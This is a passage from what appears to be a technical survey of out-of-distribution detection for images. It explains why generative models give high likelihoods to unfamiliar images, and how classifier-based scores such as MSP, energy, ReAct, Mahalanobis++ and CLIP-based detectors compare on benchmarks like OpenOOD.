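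| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

The model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. The gap is 1.075 bits per dimension, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the typical house number has a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of the typical photograph.

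PixelCNN and the VAE also assigned higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to their training data. Glow did the same with house numbers when it was trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet. But when Glow was trained on house numbers, it assigned a lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so a few odd images weren't distorting the average. Stopping training earlier wouldn't have helped, and averaging five separately trained models didn't help either. In the formula above, the volume term accounted for the house numbers' advantage, but a version of Glow whose volume term was the same for every image still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers.

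### High density without high probability

A region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, and in 3,072 dimensions the volume can matter far more. A standard bell curve in that many dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1. Samples therefore lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units from the origin, with about 95% between 54 and 57. The log density there is about 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) lower than at the origin.

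Now suppose unfamiliar data have the same mean but half the standard deviation. They lie about 28 units from the origin, where the density is $e^{1152}$ times higher than at 55 units. But a thin shell at 55 units has about $e^{2129}$ times the volume of an equally thin one at 28, so the model almost never generates a point like the unfamiliar ones. This fits the CIFAR-10 result, in which the model's samples never looked like house numbers.

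The thin shell in this example is a typical set, the region where a distribution's log density is close to its average value. Nearly all of the distribution's samples fall in this region. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that familiar images lie in the model's typical set, while house numbers lie outside it in a region of higher density.

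The image data also resemble the half-width bell curve, since house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less in all three colours. For the constant-volume version of Glow, a rough approximation of the log density predicts that such images will have a higher likelihood whatever the network's weights. Making any image greyer, which moves its pixels towards the middle value, also raised its likelihood. The approximation doesn't cover ordinary Glow, where the volume term varies.

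### Simple images

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, proposed the more general explanation that simple images have high likelihoods. They measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression, for example as a PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96.

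They also took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. The single-colour images had a higher likelihood than any other dataset they tried, although no CIFAR-10 photograph is a single colour.

With Glow's negative log-likelihood as the anomaly score, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.083. PNG file size, which requires no training, ranked the images in this pair of datasets about as badly, with an AUROC of 0.077.

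### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

A correlation with file size doesn't explain how a network trained only on photographs comes to favour simple images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside flows for the mechanism. These flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the values unchanged and uses them to transform the rest:

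$$y_{\text{change}} = (x_{\text{change}} + t)\, e^{s}.$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from the unchanged values. The volume term is the sum of the scales, so training favours large ones. But large scales also make the outputs large, which lowers the bell-curve density, unless $-t$ accurately predicts the values being changed. If the network halves its prediction errors, it can double $e^s$ without increasing the outputs. Because half of the 3,072 values change, this adds $1536 \ln 2$, or about 1,065 nats, to the log-likelihood.

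In many layers the unchanged pixels form a checkerboard, so each remaining pixel can be predicted well from its neighbours. A pixel surrounded by black pixels is probably black, whether the image shows a shirt or a digit. Large areas of one colour are the easiest to predict, which explains why simple images receive such high likelihoods.

Kirichenko and colleagues made each layer predict one half of the image from the other half, so that it could not rely on neighbouring pixels. A flow trained on images of clothing could still predict half of a handwritten digit almost perfectly from the second layer onward, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it.

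Narrowing the network that computes $s$ and $t$ reduced both effects. With this change, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits, but a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. Flows are flexible enough to separate the datasets, since one trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of house numbers did so, but the ordinary training objective doesn't require it.

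Better features helped, as they did with PatchCore. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from an ImageNet-pretrained network rather than on pixels. Flows for faces and for house numbers had AUROCs near 1 against the other datasets. The flow for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 0.73 against house numbers, though that is much better than 0.083.

Coupling layers don't fully explain these failures, because PixelCNN and VAEs fail in the same way without them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that even a single multivariate Gaussian, with no neural network, can reproduce the failures. Some energy-based models give unfamiliar images a lower likelihood, but the same paper reports that their densities for them can be inaccurate.

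### Small errors in the density

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) dispute the typical-set explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Under that explanation, images of house numbers can lie where the true density of photographs is high. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the models have estimated the density wrongly.

The error could be too small to show up in the training score or in a few thousand samples. For example, a generator could use the CIFAR-10 Glow for nearly every image but, once in a million images, use a Glow trained on house numbers. The second model gives house numbers an average of 2.057 bits per dimension. Dividing its density by a million adds 20 bits in total, or 0.0065 per dimension, so the combined model gives house numbers 2.064. Photographs stay at 3.464, and their total log-likelihood drops by about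 a millionth of a bit.

If the distribution behind CIFAR-10 never produced house numbers, the combined model would misplace one millionth of its probability. If one image in a million really were a house number, the combined model could be exactly right, and its likelihood would still be a very poor anomaly score. Misestimation and the difference between density and probability are compatible explanations, because house numbers occupy such a small volume that even a tiny amount of misplaced probability gives them a high density.

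Kirichenko and colleagues proved that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density exists that matches the first on every training image but is as high as you like on the unfamiliar ones. The training data has the same likelihood under both, so that likelihood can't be used to pick the better detector. Which one the model learns depends on the network's architecture and how training proceeds.

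Zhang and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. The bell curve illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose a detector measures only the distance from the origin, and unfamiliar data consist of the normal samples whose first coordinate is positive. This is a different distribution, but its distances follow the same pattern, so the detector flags unfamiliar data no more often than normal data.

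### Changing the coordinates

Even a perfect estimate of the density would leave a problem, because density depends on how the data are written down. Suppose a measurement $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.2 at $x = 0.1$, so the lower value looks more anomalous. Now record $y = x^3$ instead. No information is lost, since the cube root recovers $x$, but the density becomes

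$$p(y) = \frac{2x}{3x^2} = \frac{2}{3x}.$$

The density is now 0.74 at the first measurement and 6.7 at the second. Their order has reversed, so a detector with a density threshold would now flag the first measurement before the second.

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argued that even a perfect density model doesn't guarantee good anomaly detection in general, because an invertible change of coordinates can change which points have higher density. Defining an anomaly as a point of low density is therefore incomplete without a choice of coordinates. For images, raw pixel values are only one possible choice, and they weren't designed for detecting anomalies.

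A ratio of two densities avoids the problem. Li and colleagues point out that a change of coordinates multiplies $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ and $p(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. CUSUM already uses such a ratio, but computing it requires the distribution after the change. An image detector has to use a substitute for that distribution.

### Likelihood ratios and complexity correction

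Jie Ren and colleagues proposed a substitute for raw likelihood in 2019. They suspected that background pixels, such as the black area around a digit, dominate the likelihood. So they trained a second model on randomly altered images, which should mostly learn the background, and compared the two models' likelihoods. They reported an AUROC of 0.997 for detecting digits with a model trained on clothing images, and 0.912 for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10. The method requires both models to capture the background equally well, and the second model's settings need tuning.

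Serrà and colleagues used a file compressor as the second model. A compressor that stores an image in few bits is in effect giving it a high probability, so the anomaly score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the compressed file and both terms are in bits per dimension. A house number has a high likelihood but also a small file, so the correction removes much of its advantage. The following AUROCs are for models trained on CIFAR-10, with a compressor called FLIF. PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN.

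| Unfamiliar images | Glow | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction worked well in the worst case but helped much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain photographs of other everyday objects and are about as complex as CIFAR-10. Even the AUROC of 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may be too high, because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the images that the model had trained on. In the same comparison, CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.618 with the corrected Glow, when it should have been 0.5. Some of the apparent success with CIFAR-100 may therefore come from a difference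 between training images and any new images.

Detection performance also depends on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on clothing images, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

Complexity correction can also worsen a detector that already works. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared several corrections on a VAE trained on images of clothing. The plain likelihood perfectly separated clothing from random noise and from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, but complexity correction reduced the AUROC to 0.490 and 0.508. Ren's ratio scored well on both but got only 0.546 on house numbers, where the plain likelihood got 0.998. The paper's own method, which changes how the model is trained, averaged 0.976 over eight datasets. Its lowest result was 0.887, on handwritten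 Japanese characters.

### Testing for typicality

If familiar images lie in the typical set, a detector should flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for a batch of $M$ images:

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|.$$

$H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. The threshold was set so that about 99% of many random batches of held-out familiar images fell below it.

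With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. But it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. A Glow trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same likelihoods as faces. Their average was closer to $H$ than the average for new faces, so no threshold could have separated them.

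The need for batches is a serious limitation. Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications, inputs don't arrive in groups that are all familiar or all unfamiliar. Serrà and colleagues tried a similar two-sided score on single images. With Glow, the score's AUROC was 0.845 for house numbers, but 0.576 for CIFAR-100 and 0.458 for faces.

Whether a point is typical also depends on what one measures. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the bell curve in many dimensions. The origin is highly atypical in its distance from the origin, which is zero, but typical in the average of its coordinates, because samples also have averages near zero. The point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 lies 55.4 units from the origin, about as far as a typical sample, but its average is 55 standard deviations above the expected value.

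As another fix, Hyunsun Choi and colleagues trained several generative models and penalised images whose likelihoods varied between them. They reported a perfect AUROC for detecting house numbers with models trained on CIFAR-10, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce their results.

### Better density models and worse detectors

These problems are unlikely to disappear as generative models improve, judging by several experiments that Li and colleagues ran alongside their case against classifier-based detection.

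In the simplest, one-dimensional example, familiar data follow N(0,1), unfamiliar data follow N(2,1), and the model is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable mean. A mean of 0 fits the familiar data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.855, because some familiar points on the left get anomaly scores as high as those of unfamiliar points on the right. Moving the mean far to the left makes the fit terrible but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the anomaly score now increases from left to right across the data. This works only because the unfamiliar data are on the right. If they followed N(−2,1), the same model would have an AUROC of 0.079.

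Li and colleagues found something similar with real features. They took the features of ImageNet photographs from a pretrained network and fitted a Gaussian mixture, with one bell curve for each class. They then replaced the estimated covariance, in stages, with one that ignores correlations and differences in spread. At every stage the likelihood of familiar images fell, but the detection of photographs from new classes improved.

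They also trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on faces and tested them against CIFAR-10. The flows with the lowest likelihoods were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point further gains in likelihood came with a lower AUROC. The likelihood a model assigns to familiar data is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will detect unfamiliar data.

Another example suggests why modelling extra detail can make anomaly detection worse. Suppose half of the familiar images show dogs, split evenly among 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, split evenly among 10. A model that learns the frequency of every breed gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. Dogs then look far more anomalous than cats, which doesn't help if the goal is to detect aeroplanes. A coarser model with only the categories "dog" and "cat" would work better, but choosing the right level of detail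 requires some idea of what the detector has to find.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn by adding noise to training images and predicting how to remove it. Combining their prediction errors at many noise levels gives an approximate likelihood for an image. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the contributions from low noise levels, just as it affects the likelihoods of older models. The paper proposed a likelihood ratio that corrects for complexity, with results comparable to those of the best generative detectors of the time.

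Another approach adds noise to a new image, lets the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. Like an autoencoder, this detector fails if the model can restore unfamiliar images too. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as the anomaly score. It detected photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection fairly well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. The model often restored the noisy textures accurately, although it had never trained on the collection they came from.

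Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute part of the difficulty to reducing each image to one number. Their method, DISC, takes several measurements at different noise levels as an image is denoised. One compares local structure before and after denoising, and another compares features from a pretrained network.

The measurements respond to different changes. With a model trained on pictures of butterflies, the structural measure separated flipped and partly blacked-out pictures from normal ones. The feature-based measure changed sharply for CIFAR photographs but stayed fairly stable for the blacked-out pictures. Jaziri and colleagues report that DISC matches or beats the best existing detectors on images and tables, and can distinguish different kinds of shift. That would let an engineer clean up noisy images but retrain the model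 when new classes appear. Identifying the kind of shift from the scores of standard detectors was much less accurate, because different kinds of unfamiliar images had overlapping scores.

The theorem of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also applies to DISC. Jaziri and colleagues extend it to show that a single score can't distinguish every pair of unfamiliar distributions, but the same argument applies to a list of scores whenever different images can produce the same list. Adding measurements reduces the shifts that the detector can't detect, but someone still has to choose which measurements to include.

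## Image classifiers shown classes they were never trained on

An ImageNet classifier sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog but no giraffe. Given a photograph of a giraffe, it will still choose one of the 1,000. A generative model learns only from images, whereas a classifier also uses labels to learn which differences between images matter, and detectors can reuse that knowledge. Most of them take a finished classifier and compute an anomaly score from the numbers inside it, without retraining it. Researchers call this post-hoc detection.

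The numbers come from the classifier's last two steps. ResNet-50, a widely used network, turns a photograph $x$ into 2,048 penultimate-layer features, $\phi(x)$. It then combines these features into one number per class, called a logit:

$$f_c(x) = w_c\cdot\phi(x) + b_c.$$

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

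### Scores from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c(x).$$

A familiar photograph usually matches one class much better than the others, while a giraffe ought to match several classes about equally badly. But the score confuses unfamiliar images with difficult ones. A clear photograph of a sled dog may get 50% for "Siberian husky" and 50% for "malamute", and it then looks more anomalous than a giraffe that the network confidently misclassifies. (Li and colleagues object more broadly that scores like this answer the wrong question.)

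Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. With two classes, logits of (10, 0) and (2, −8) both give the first class a probability of 0.99995. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the level:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}.$$

The energies of the two examples are about −10 and −2, so the second image is more anomalous. Energy is usually close to the negative of the largest logit, which measures the strongest evidence for any class. A weakness of energy is that ordinary training doesn't control its level. Adding 5 to every logit of an image lowers its energy by 5 without changing the probabilities, so the training loss stays the same. Familiar images still tend to have low energy in practice.

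ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps the softmax but changes it in two ways. It first divides the logits by a temperature $T$, such as 1,000. For $C$ classes and a large $T$, the maximum probability is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max} - \bar f}{T}\right),$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar f$ is their average. Suppose the sled dog has logits of (10, 9, 0), and an unfamiliar animal has (10, 5, 5). MSP gives them 73% and 99%, so the dog looks more anomalous. At a high temperature the order reverses, because the dog's largest logit is 3.7 above its average and the other animal's is only 3.3 above.

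ODIN's other change is to nudge every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the predicted class $\hat y$ more probable:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\big).$$

ODIN's small perturbation of each input image tends to raise the maximum probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It takes extra computation for each image, and somebody has to choose the temperature $T$ and the perturbation size $\varepsilon$. ODIN still can't distinguish the logits (10, 0) from (2, −8), because both pairs give the same softmax probabilities.

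Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, compared these scores using a ResNet-50 and four common test sets. The average FPR@95 was 64.8% for MSP, 57.5% for energy and 56.5% for ODIN.

### Activation clipping

An unfamiliar image sometimes produces a few extremely large features, which can inflate the logits. ReAct, from 2021, caps every feature at a limit $c$ before computing the logits and energy:

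$$\bar\phi_i(x) = \min(\phi_i(x),\, c).$$

Suppose a logit is the sum of four features. A familiar image with features (2, 2, 2, 2) has a logit of 8, and an unfamiliar one with features (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 9) has a logit of 10.5. Capping each feature at 2 leaves the familiar image's logit at 8 and lowers the unfamiliar one's to 3.5.

In Hassan and colleagues' comparison, clipping reduced the energy score's FPR@95 from 57.5% to 30.8%. Their own method, Catalyst, multiplies the score by a factor based on statistics such as each feature's average or peak over the image. Combined with ReAct, it lowered FPR@95 to 17.0%. However, it was little better at telling CIFAR-10 from the similar photographs of CIFAR-100.

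ReAct's clipping doesn't work for every network. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five test sets. One of the classifiers was a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 76.2% for the ResNet-50 that most earlier papers used. For this network, energy with clipping missed 99.4% of the unfamiliar images, slightly more than energy alone. Whether ReAct helps therefore seems to depend on how the network learned its features.

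### Distances between features

In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to a classifier's features. The detector computes the mean $\mu_c$ of each class's training features and one covariance matrix that all the classes share. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

$$s(x) = \min_c D^2\big(\phi(x), \mu_c\big).$$

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein found that many good classifiers violate both assumptions. The score missed 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in one test set when used with SwinV2-B, a network with 87.1% accuracy, but only 31.3% when used with a less accurate vision transformer.

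Much of the difference has been traced to the length of the feature vectors. Suppose the class means are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the covariance matrix has no effect. A familiar image with a long feature vector, (6, 0), has a squared distance of 9 from its class mean. An unfamiliar image with a short feature vector, (0.5, 0.5), has a squared distance of only 6.5 from either mean, so it looks more familiar. Images of a single colour tend to produce short feature vectors, which explains why the Mahalanobis score can fail on images that should be trivial to detect.

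The remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before computing anything else. In the example, the familiar image then coincides with its class mean, and the unfamiliar one has a squared distance of 0.59. The miss rate dropped from 58.2% to 31.3% for SwinV2-B, and from 42.5% to 34.9% on average across all 44 classifiers and five test sets. Normalising didn't help two vision transformers whose feature lengths already behaved roughly as the bell-curve model predicts.

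A kNN detector doesn't need the bell-curve assumption. It can use the same normalised features, and if $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$th nearest training image, the anomaly score is

$$s(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert} - \frac{\phi(x_{(k)})}{\lVert\phi(x_{(k)})\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

kNN's drawback is that it has to store and search the training features, which take up about 10 gigabytes for 1.2 million ImageNet photographs with 2,048 features each. Mahalanobis++ was also more accurate in Müller and Hein's tests, where kNN had an average FPR@95 of 48.9%.

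ViM, which Haoqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines features with logits. It finds the main directions of the training features, as PCA does, and measures the length $r(x)$ of the part of the new feature vector that lies outside them. A constant $\alpha$ rescales this length so that, over the training images, its average equals the average largest logit. The result acts as the logit of an extra class meaning "none of the above", and the anomaly score is that class's probability:

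$$s(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}}.$$

With ordinary logits of (10, 0), an extra logit of 8 gives a score of 0.12, and an extra logit of 12 gives 0.88. This score ranks images in the same order as $\alpha r(x) + E(x)$, so ViM in effect adds a PCA reconstruction error to the energy.

An unfamiliar species of animal may vary along the same main directions as familiar ones, in which case $r(x)$ is of little use for detecting it. With SwinV2-B, ViM missed 1.7% of plant photographs from iNaturalist but 75.7% of SSB-hard, a collection of objects closely related to ImageNet's classes. MSP missed 63.8% of SSB-hard.

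### Training on outliers and averaging several networks

Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. The classifier also trains on a collection of unrelated images, and learns to give every class the same probability for them:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log p_c(x)\right].$$

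The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. With ten classes, an outlier adds the least to the second term, 2.30, when the classifier gives each class a probability of 10%. It adds 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. After training, MSP works better as an anomaly score, at least for images that resemble the outliers, but Li and colleagues found that the training harmed the classifier.

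Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure for OpenOOD v1.5. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for near-OOD images from 0.880 to 0.948. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC rose only from 0.833 to 0.848, and the far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.890. The CIFAR-10 result may overstate the benefit, because the outliers used in training and some of the near-OOD test images come from ImageNet, although from different classes.

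A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data. They should agree on familiar images, where the data determine the answer, and have more freedom to disagree elsewhere. If $\bar p$ is their average prediction and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, the disagreement is

$$s(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M H(p^{(m)}).$$

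If one network gives (0.99, 0.01) and another gives (0.01, 0.99), their average is (0.5, 0.5) and their disagreement is 0.64. If both give (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same but the disagreement is 0, so this score can classify an ambiguous sled dog as familiar. However, training and prediction take $M$ times as much computation, and the networks may all make the same mistake.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) tested a related method, which learns a probability distribution over a network's weights and averages the predictions of 500 networks drawn from it. With 5,000 handwritten digits as training data, the entropy of the average prediction detected clothing images with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.793 for a single network's entropy and 0.938 for the disagreement score. On CIFAR-10, where the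 networks started from ImageNet-pretrained weights, averaging raised the AUROC for house numbers only from 0.908 to 0.911, and the disagreement score did much worse, at 0.790.

### Detection from a list of class names

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and captions from the web. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training makes the two outputs similar when a caption matches an image. To build a classifier, a user only has to write down the class names. The usual anomaly score, maximum concept matching, is MSP with similarities in place of logits:

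$$s(x) = 1 - \max_c \frac{e^{\cos(I(x),\,T(t_c))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(I(x),\,T(t_j))/\tau}}.$$

$I(x)$ is the image's encoding, $T(t_c)$ is the encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a malamute", and $\tau$ is a temperature. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 with one class name and 0.20 with each of the other 999, the best match gets a probability of 96% at $\tau = 0.01$. If the highest similarity is only 0.25, that probability falls to 13%, and the image looks unfamiliar.

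This detector needs no images from the user, but its results vary. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) report an average FPR@95 of 42.3% on four far-OOD test sets for one version of CLIP. They reduced it to 30.7% by averaging scores from several of the image encoder's layers instead of using only the last layer. They used unlabelled familiar images to choose the layers. Most of the gain came from textures, where FPR@95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, but on the SUN collection of scenes it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

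Another approach gives the model names for things that are not in the familiar classes. NegLabel adds thousands of such negative labels and measures their share of the total similarity:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}, \qquad a(x,t) = e^{\cos(I(x),T(t))/\tau}.$$

Here $t_c$ are the familiar names and $\hat t_m$ are the negative ones. A single negative label with a similarity of 0.31 to the first image above is enough to give that image an anomaly score of 0.72. The method works well if the list happens to contain a word that fits the image, but a list without "giraffe" or any similar animal may not help with a giraffe.

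For models like CLIP, "out-of-distribution" usually means that an image matches none of the class names the user listed. CLIP almost certainly saw giraffes during training, with captions that named them, so a giraffe counts as out-of-distribution only until the user adds the word to the list, which requires no change to the network. An image from a new kind of scanner, however, may differ from everything in the training data and still match a listed name. Users can't check what CLIP was trained on, because OpenAI didn't publish the data. Detecting images that don't belong to any listed class is useful, but it is weak evidence of whether the model has learned to interpret them.

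### OpenOOD v1.5 and its 2023 ranking

Before OpenOOD, researchers often tested their methods on different images and tuned them on the test data. Zhang and colleagues standardised the procedure. For ImageNet, they use 45,000 validation photographs as familiar test images and another 5,000 for tuning. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 classes, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images. The far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of web photographs. Another 1,763 OpenImage-O images are reserved for tuning. Researchers must choose the settings that maximise AUROC on the tuning images before they run the final test.

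Nearly 40 methods were tested. Some of the AUROCs for post-hoc scores are below, with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a smaller ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. ASH removes most of the activations in the features and adjusts the rest.

| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.753 |
| ReAct | 0.774 | 0.937 | 0.871 |
| MSP | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.880 |
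| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| ODIN | 0.748 | 0.895 | 0.829 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.927 | 0.887 |
| kNN | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.842 |

ASH was the best of the eight methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, while kNN was the best on CIFAR-10 but did worse than MSP on near-OOD ImageNet images. Most of the progress since MSP had been on far-OOD images. Training the ResNet-50 with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each photograph, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822, a larger gain than the gap between ASH and MSP.

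The ranking depended heavily on the network, so it is now mostly of historical interest. The Mahalanobis score came last in this table, but two years later Müller and Hein tested 16 scores on 44 networks, and its normalised version was the best for 30 of them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, applied 21 post-hoc scores to EVA02-L, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. These are the best results for each test set:

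| Test set | Group | Best score | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | ViM | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| ImageNet-OOD | near | NECO | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| NINCO | near | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Textures | far | Mahalanobis++ | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| OpenImage-O | far | Mahalanobis++ | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| iNaturalist plants | far | ViM | 1.2% | 0.998 |

NECO measures how much of a feature vector lies in the main directions of the training features. The table is slightly optimistic because the best score for each test set was chosen after seeing the results, which a user can't do. It also shows that the old grouping of test sets no longer fits. OpenOOD classed Textures as "far" because it was easy for 2023 detectors, but EVA02-L misses more of the images in Textures than of those in NINCO.

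The improvement since 2023 has come more from better networks than from better scores. In Müller and Hein's tests, plain MSP had an average FPR@95 of 27.0% with a version of EVA02-L, while even the best of the 16 scores had 49.5% with ResNet-50. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, helped particularly. With ConvNeXtV2-L, it reduced the NINCO miss rate of Mahalanobis++ from 43.0% to 18.4%.

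That gain needs a caveat similar to the one about CLIP. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD take their images from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on it has probably already learned many of the supposedly unfamiliar classes from labeled images. Its features may separate those classes well for that reason, and the miss rate may not be the same for a truly new kind of object.

Zero-shot detectors are competitive on some far-OOD images but lag on near-OOD ones. A negative-label method from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an FPR@95 of 18.2% on Textures, lower than the best EVA02-L result, but 60.9% on NINCO. Part of the difference may come from the underlying networks, as the method doesn't train on ImageNet.

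### Test images with the wrong labels

Some test images labeled unfamiliar contain ImageNet classes. A scene photograph may show a lakeside, which is an ImageNet class, or have a dog of an ImageNet breed in one corner. If a detector accepts such an image, the benchmark counts a false positive even though the detector was right. If 20% of the images labeled unfamiliar were familiar, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images would have an FPR@95 of 19% instead of 0.

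*In or Out?* (2023) examined the popular test sets, found that many detectors work better than their published miss rates suggested, and introduced NINCO as a replacement. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO covers 64 classes, and its creators checked every image by hand. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced a larger hand-checked set, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined cleaned samples from eleven older test sets. EVA02-L's best FPR@95 was 12.2% on the combined set but above 20% on six of the eleven full sets. The sets differ in size, so this comparison shows only roughly how much contamination affected the results.

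Even with clean labels, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD took their images from outside ImageNet's own test set, so a detector might respond to differences in how people collected the photographs. To avoid this, Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for unfamiliar objects among ImageNet's validation images. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 of them and could not assign 2,597 to any of the 1,000 classes. At least two annotators reviewed each of these, using a language model's description and a reverse image search, and agreed that 655 show an identifiable object outside ImageNet's classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray".

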